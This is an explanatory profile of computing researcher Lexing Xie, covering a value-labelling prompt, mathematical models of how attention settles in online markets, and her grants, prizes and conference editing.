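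Asking about everything at once was clearly better on Reddit, although the score of 0.43 is still low. To find out why, the researchers went back to separate questions but told the model its earlier answers for the other four foundations. F1 rose by 0.09 to 0.29. This suggests that the values give the model information about one another. Adding definitions, examples or a request to explain its reasoning did not significantly improve results on the moral foundations.

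MoVa beat Mformer significantly on three of four datasets of unfamiliar text, but Mformer remained better on the kinds of text it had been trained on. The abstract's claim that the prompt outperforms specially trained models therefore needs qualifying. On a further test of unfamiliar texts, the prompt's accuracy was 0.87 for Schwartz's values but only 0.60 for moral foundations.

The team also used MoVa to check psychological questionnaires, whose questions are each supposed to measure one value. It flagged 17 of the 40 questions in a survey of Schwartz's values as measuring more than one. In a survey of moral foundations, it scored a question about whether laws should treat everyone fairly for authority as well as fairness. This seems a good use for the tool, since a person can review every flagged question. Chen and colleagues advise against relying on its labels for individual texts, and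 note that their data are mostly in English and their schemes mostly Western.

### Attention as a market

Xie's work on platforms became more mathematical when she collaborated with Haiqing Zhu and Yun Kuen Cheung, who was at Royal Holloway, University of London, in 2023 and at ANU by 2025. Her earlier studies had measured where attention went, and the three researchers now asked where it would settle if users, platforms and creators kept responding to one another.

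The starting point was Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which about 14,300 people chose among 48 unknown songs. The organisers divided participants into separate groups and showed many of them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups.

In *Stability and Efficiency of Personalised Cultural Markets* (2023), Zhu, Cheung and Xie used a two-step model of such choices. A user first picks an item to try, then decides whether to "buy" it, which here means spending attention on it. The chance of trying item j is

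v_j φ_j^r ÷ Σ v_k φ_k^r, summed over all items k

- v_j is the item's visibility, which depends on its appeal and where the platform places it.
- φ_j is its current share of all purchases.
- r is the strength of social influence. At r = 0 popularity has no effect, and a larger r means that users follow the crowd more.

After trying the item, the user buys it with probability q_j, the item's quality, so the chance that the next purchase is item j is proportional to v_j q_j φ_j^r.

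One of the settings in Xie's slides has three equally visible items with qualities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In this example, r = 0.5 and each item starts with a third of the market. An item's share in the next round is its quality multiplied by the square root of its current share, rescaled so that all the shares add up to 100%.

| Round | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | −0.790 |
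| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | −0.449 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 24.9% | 70.3% | −0.399 |
| 3 | 3.2% | 22.2% | 74.6% | −0.391 |
| Limit | 2.2% | 19.6% | 78.3% | −0.388 |

Item 3 is twice as good as item 2 but ends up with four times the attention. The market reaches the same limit from any starting shares, as long as each item's share is above zero.

The last column is a potential function: a single number, calculated from the state of the whole market, that the participants' separate choices push in one direction. Here it is

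Ψ = Σ φ_j log(v_j q_j) − (1 − r) Σ φ_j log φ_j

The first part is larger when attention goes to good, visible items. The second is larger when attention is spread out, and it disappears at r = 1, when the item with the highest v_j q_j gets all the attention. Ψ rises every round, even though no user is trying to increase it.

Zhu and colleagues proved this by showing that the market performs mirror descent, a standard step-by-step method for finding a function's lowest point. When the variables are shares, each step multiplies every share by a factor that depends on the function's slope, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. For −Ψ, the factor is proportional to v_j q_j φ_j^(r − 1). Multiplying it by the current share φ_j gives v_j q_j φ_j^r, which is the market's rule. Known results about mirror descent therefore apply to the market.

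The proof that the market settles requires r below 1, fixed visibility and a positive starting share for every item. It extends to users with different tastes only if r is the same for everyone and either visibility or quality is the same for all types of user. Real personalised recommendations usually vary both visibility and quality. The fixed visibility condition also limits the proof, because the Music Lab list that sorted songs by downloads kept changing their visibility.

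### When creators respond

Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2025), in *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets*, let visibility change and added creators who choose the quality of their work. If s_j is the chance that a user tries creator j's item, the creator picks the quality q that maximises

s_j q − c_j(q)

where c_j(q) is the cost of making something of that quality. If the cost is q², the best choice is q = s_j ÷ 2. A creator with 40% of the exposure chooses a quality of 0.2, and one with 60% chooses 0.3. More exposure leads to better work, which attracts more attention and so more exposure.

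This extra loop can change the outcome. Suppose three creators have the same costs and visibility, and begin with exposures of 50%, 30% and 20%. With cost q², each creator's next exposure is proportional to s_j^(2r). If r = 0.3, the exponent is 0.6, so the gaps shrink and all three end up equal. If r = 0.6, the exponent is 1.2, so the gaps grow and the first creator eventually takes the whole market, only because it started ahead.

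There is still a potential function, but it may now have several low points. Which guarantee applies depends on its shape:

- Global convergence: the market reaches the same equilibrium from any start with positive shares. This requires r below 1 and creators who don't change quality too sharply when their exposure changes. With cost q², it holds for r below 0.5.
- Local convergence: the market settles at a particular low point only if it starts close enough to it. The function must also curve upwards around that point, and the market's steps must be small enough for the curvature. Nobody chooses the step size, because it follows from how users and creators behave.

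Both guarantees assume that costs rise at an increasing rate with quality and that the platform keeps visibility fixed. Ranking by popularity acts like a larger r, which makes global convergence harder to achieve, while demoting popular items has the opposite effect. For rankings that use quality, the match with mirror descent is exact if creators respond after every round of users' choices. If creators wait for those choices to settle, Zhu and colleagues show only a resemblance to a version of mirror descent that also uses the previous step.

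They simulated 50 creators from 100 random starting points. Ranking by both quality and popularity produced the highest exposure-weighted average quality, but it also concentrated attention the most. With r = 0.3, every starting point led to the same equilibrium under a given ranking. The theory predicts this because the simulated costs and rankings all meet the condition for global convergence at that value. Those runs therefore don't test the harder cases with several possible outcomes.

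The research suggests that a platform could steer the market towards an outcome it wants by choosing its ranking rule. This result comes from a model in which quality is a single number that everyone agrees on and the platform can measure. The researchers have not yet tested it on the behaviour of real creators.

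## What are Xie's current role, honours and funding?

As of late 2026, Xie is a professor in ANU's School of Computing, head of the Computational Media Lab and director of the Integrated AI Network. She signs the network's *Welcome to the ANU Integrated Artificial Intelligence Network* as director, and no successor appears in its news up to 5 November 2026. According to ANU, her latest interests are the mathematics of attention markets, human decisions, and the use of AI to close information gaps about climate change.

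### The Integrated AI Network

The network links ANU researchers who study AI with others who use it in their own fields. It is HMI under a new name, according to ANU's profile of Xueyin Zha, the doctoral researcher who leads the network's research students. That would explain why Xie's 2025 slides mention the network but not HMI.

The ANU Integrated AI Network has a much wider remit than HMI, which concentrated on the moral and social side of AI. Its 12 research areas include robotics, computer vision, biomedicine and creative AI. Its climate researchers forecast sea surface temperature and the future state of the Great Barrier Reef. Xie's work on platforms fits best under "markets and computation".

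The network seems to work mainly by bringing people together. It holds events, its students and postdoctoral fellows meet regularly, and Zha runs a fortnightly seminar that combines computer science, sociology, ethics and politics. Much of its recent news is general ANU computing news, such as a programme to teach AI-assisted coding with support from Google and Anthropic. It is therefore hard to tell which research happened only because of the network.

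Xie was more directly involved in a one-day workshop in August 2025 on AI for climate, safety and the environment. Her lab hosted it with the network and two research programmes connected to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. More than 50 people attended, according to Liu and Zhuang (2025) in *AI4Good Workshop 2025*. Ingmar Weber of Saarland University showed how satellite images can help researchers study migration and poverty, and Xuemei Bai of ANU asked how AI could help cities cope with climate change. Xie spoke about the information gaps between climate science, policy and people's decisions. Yue Liu and Xiuyuan Yuan presented related work on comparing complex documents, using workplace safety regulations and the UN climate convention as examples.

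The participants concluded that a person and a language model may interpret the same rule differently because ordinary language is ambiguous, and that gaps in training data can create risks. They also thought that older methods, such as software that follows fixed rules, are sometimes more efficient and easier to trust than AI. That is sensible for safety compliance, where an inspector must be able to point to the rule a company broke.

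### The Future Fellowship

Xie's largest known grant is a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that funds much of Australia's university research. It is worth A$1,113,857 over four years, according to the ARC's *Minister's Approval for ARC Future Fellowships for Funding Commencing in 2023 Schedule* (2023). Only the first year's A$271,138 was firm at the time, and the later amounts were indicative. The minister approved the award on 24 July 2023, and it was announced publicly three days later (Australian Research Council, 2023). The project runs from 26 June 2024 to 26 June 2028, according to ANU's *Computational Mechanisms of Online Attention Markets*.

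The scheme supports mid-career researchers and helps universities recruit and keep them. The Australian Research Council funded 100 of 505 applications in Xie's round, according to its *Selection Report*. The applicant's record and abilities counted for half of each assessment, and the project's quality and originality for a quarter.

Most of the money goes towards Xie's salary. The ARC contributes at one of three salary levels and adds up to A$60,000 a year for project costs. At the middle level, A$199,824 a year, the most that anyone could receive over four years is

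4 × (199,824 + 60,000) = A$1,039,296

Xie's total is higher, so she must be on the top level of A$234,573 a year. Over four years, that comes to about A$938,000 for salary and related employment costs, which leaves about A$176,000 for research. At the top level, the ARC looks for outstanding research, international standing and experience of managing large projects, and it funded 35 of the 203 applicants.

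The project has three parts: working out mathematically how individual choices add up to collective trends, designing methods to estimate and influence where attention goes, and turning those methods into tools. The intended users are online audiences, content creators, platforms and regulators. In her case for the project's national benefit, Xie argued that researchers can predict whether one person will like or share something, but not what happens on a mass scale, so nobody can stop harmful content from going viral. She planned to demonstrate the software to regulators and help them predict trends before setting policy.

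Better forecasts would help a regulator, but the regulator would also need legal power over rankings, or at least access to the platform's data, because the platform controls the ranking rule in Xie's attention-market models. The models don't separately represent whether an item is false or harmful. A method for slowing down rumours might also help people spread them.

### Earlier and parallel grants

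Xie's lab had won Australian Research Council (ARC) funding for a related project in November 2017. The ARC's *Promoting fairness in online attention* (2018) describes a plan to measure unfairness and mistrust online, then design ways to spread attention more evenly and reduce bias. The grant was also meant to fund online experiments to test those remedies, which would have gone further than the lab's observational studies of YouTube. The ARC first awarded A$332,516 for 2018 to 2020. After several changes, the grant came to A$327,837 and ran from June 2018 to September 2022.

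A third ARC grant, worth A$521,114, supports Xie's work with Yun Kuen Cheung from January 2024 to 31 December 2026. Research Data Australia's *Interactions of Human and Machine Intelligence in Modern Economic Systems* gives examples of the problems that motivated the project: sudden market plunges with no apparent economic cause, recommendations that promote extremism, and algorithms that lead to the exploitation of gig workers. The grant funds theoretical work on when such systems are stable, and designs that make them fairer and more transparent.

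Attention markets can settle, but some equally simple systems never do, as Cheung and Xie, in *Economic Views of Large-Scale Online Behaviors*, explain with a standard learning rule called multiplicative weights. Each player in a repeated game keeps a running total, w_j, of what each action j would have earned so far. The player then chooses action j with probability

e^(ε w_j) ÷ Σ e^(ε w_k), summed over all actions k

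where ε is a small positive number that controls how strongly the player responds to past results. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the total for rock is 1, the other totals are 0 and ε is 0.1. The player will choose rock about 35.6% of the time and each of the others about 32.2%.

Cheung and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2019 that this leads to chaos in almost every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, meaning that a tiny difference in the running totals can grow into a very different state later. To study this, Cheung and other collaborators start with a small region of possible states and calculate how its volume changes as play continues. If the volume keeps growing, so does the range of possible outcomes.

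The remedy depends on the type of game. Multiplicative weights is more stable when the players' interests align than when they conflict, while a slight variant of the algorithm is more stable when they conflict. A regulator could therefore try to change the incentives or require a different algorithm. Cheung and Xie also want to know how efficiency and stability change when a market has to meet a social rule, for example that Uber drivers with similar profiles should earn similar amounts. The theorem covers only two players, so it is far from explaining a crash on a real stock exchange.

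Outside Australia, Xie's main funder has been the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), which pays for basic research. Cheung and Xie list four projects, without the sums:

- 2012–2013: *The Role of Content and Context in Social Media Epidemics*, led by Xie alone
- 2015–2018: *The Anatomy of Social Media Popularity*, with Manuel Cebrian and Pascal Van Hentenryck
- 2019–2021: *Linking Online Attention to Measurable Actions*, led by Xie alone
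- 2020–2022: *Linking Online Engagement to Pandemic Responses*, with Yu-Ru Lin

Xie's group developed the HIP model of video views during the 2015 project. The group presented its work at AFOSR's Trust and Influence programme reviews in 2016 and 2017. The Air Force funding also led to a 2023 study of how people in eight countries consumed news about COVID-19. Xie has also had support from CSIRO and Data to Decisions, an Australian research centre that worked with her lab for three years until 2019.

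### Prizes and lectureships

The Chris Wallace Award is probably Xie's most important research prize, because it recognises several years of work. It comes from CORE, an association of university computing departments in Australia and New Zealand. Under the rules in CORE's *The Chris Wallace Award for Outstanding Research Contribution*, it goes to an academic for notable research done in either country over the previous four years. Full professors can't win it, and Xie was then an associate professor. The lab did most of its early studies of popularity on YouTube in the four years before her award.

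Xie's lab announced the award in October 2017, according to the ANU Computational Media Lab's *Honours and recognitions*, but CORE counts it as the 2018 award. She gave an invited talk as the winner at a conference in Brisbane that began on 30 January 2018, according to the UQ Research Computing Centre's *Award-winning researchers to speak at ACSW 2018* (2018).

In 2016 and 2017 Xie was also a distinguished lecturer of the IEEE Circuits and Systems Society, part of the international engineering body IEEE. The society chooses established researchers to give talks to its local branches. One such event drew 43 engineers, academics and students, according to IEEE Circuits and Systems Magazine (2019). Xie gave a distinguished lecture at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in 2017, probably in that role.

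Her paper prizes cover a wider range of subjects. Columbia University lists four best student paper awards, and her lab adds an honourable mention in 2019:

| Year | Conference | Subject | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | ACM Multimedia | Making short, coherent summaries of video with sound | Best student paper |
| 2004 | IEEE Image Processing | Finding meaningful patterns over time in video | Best student paper |
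| 2005 | ACM Multimedia | Telling photographs from computer graphics by their geometry | Best student paper |
| 2007 | Joint Conference on Digital Libraries | Labelling images with the help of social networks | Best student paper |
| 2019 | ACM CSCW | Attention flow between music videos on YouTube | Honourable mention |

Xie joined IBM with the Josef Raviv fellowship and was on its staff by 2007, so the student on that year's paper was one of her co-authors.

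Xie's biographies give a total of seven paper prizes for 2002 to 2019 but describe them differently. The ANU Integrated AI Network's *About Lexing Xie, Integrated AI's Director* lists seven best paper and best student paper awards, while the University of Texas biography lists seven "paper awards and honourable mentions". The Texas wording is probably right, because the only paper prize her lab lists for 2019 was an honourable mention. Two of the seven are missing from the table. Xie and three people from Tsinghua won a prize in an ACM Multimedia challenge in 2012, but it is unclear whether she counts it among the seven.

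### Editing and running conferences

Xie was the first editor-in-chief of the International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM), where her lab has presented several papers. Computing researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so the people who organise the reviewing have a lot of influence over what appears. ICWSM combines computer science with fields such as linguistics, psychology and sociology, according to AAAI, the AI association that sponsors it.

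Conferences usually have programme chairs and journals have editors-in-chief, but ICWSM needs both kinds of work because it reviews papers much as a journal does. It has three submission deadlines a year and lets authors revise and resubmit papers, according to *Submission data for 2023 CORE conference ranking process* (Joseph, Budak and colleagues, 2023). Someone therefore has to keep standards consistent across deadlines and make sure that revised papers get a fair second review. Xie also edited the 2021 proceedings with Ceren Budak, Meeyoung Cha and Daniele Quercia, according to researchr's *ICWSM 2021*.

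In 2024 she was one of five programme chairs of ACM Multimedia in Melbourne. She had won student prizes at earlier editions of the conference in 2002 and 2005. The chairs handled 4,385 submissions, 43% more than the year before, and accepted 1,150 of them (Subramanian, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Proceedings of the 32nd ACM International Conference on Multimedia*). They recruited 4,370 reviewers and assigned at least four to each paper, or about four papers per reviewer. Another 305 senior researchers supervised the reviews and helped make the decisions.

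The chairs also tried to make the reviewing fairer. Reviewers could previously bid for the papers they wanted, which made it easier for groups of friends to review one another. The 2024 chairs ended bidding and used software to match papers with reviewers. They also appointed an advocate to look into authors' complaints about unfair reviews, and published the reviews of every accepted paper. Subramanian and colleagues present these changes as joint decisions, so it is unclear which ideas were Xie's.
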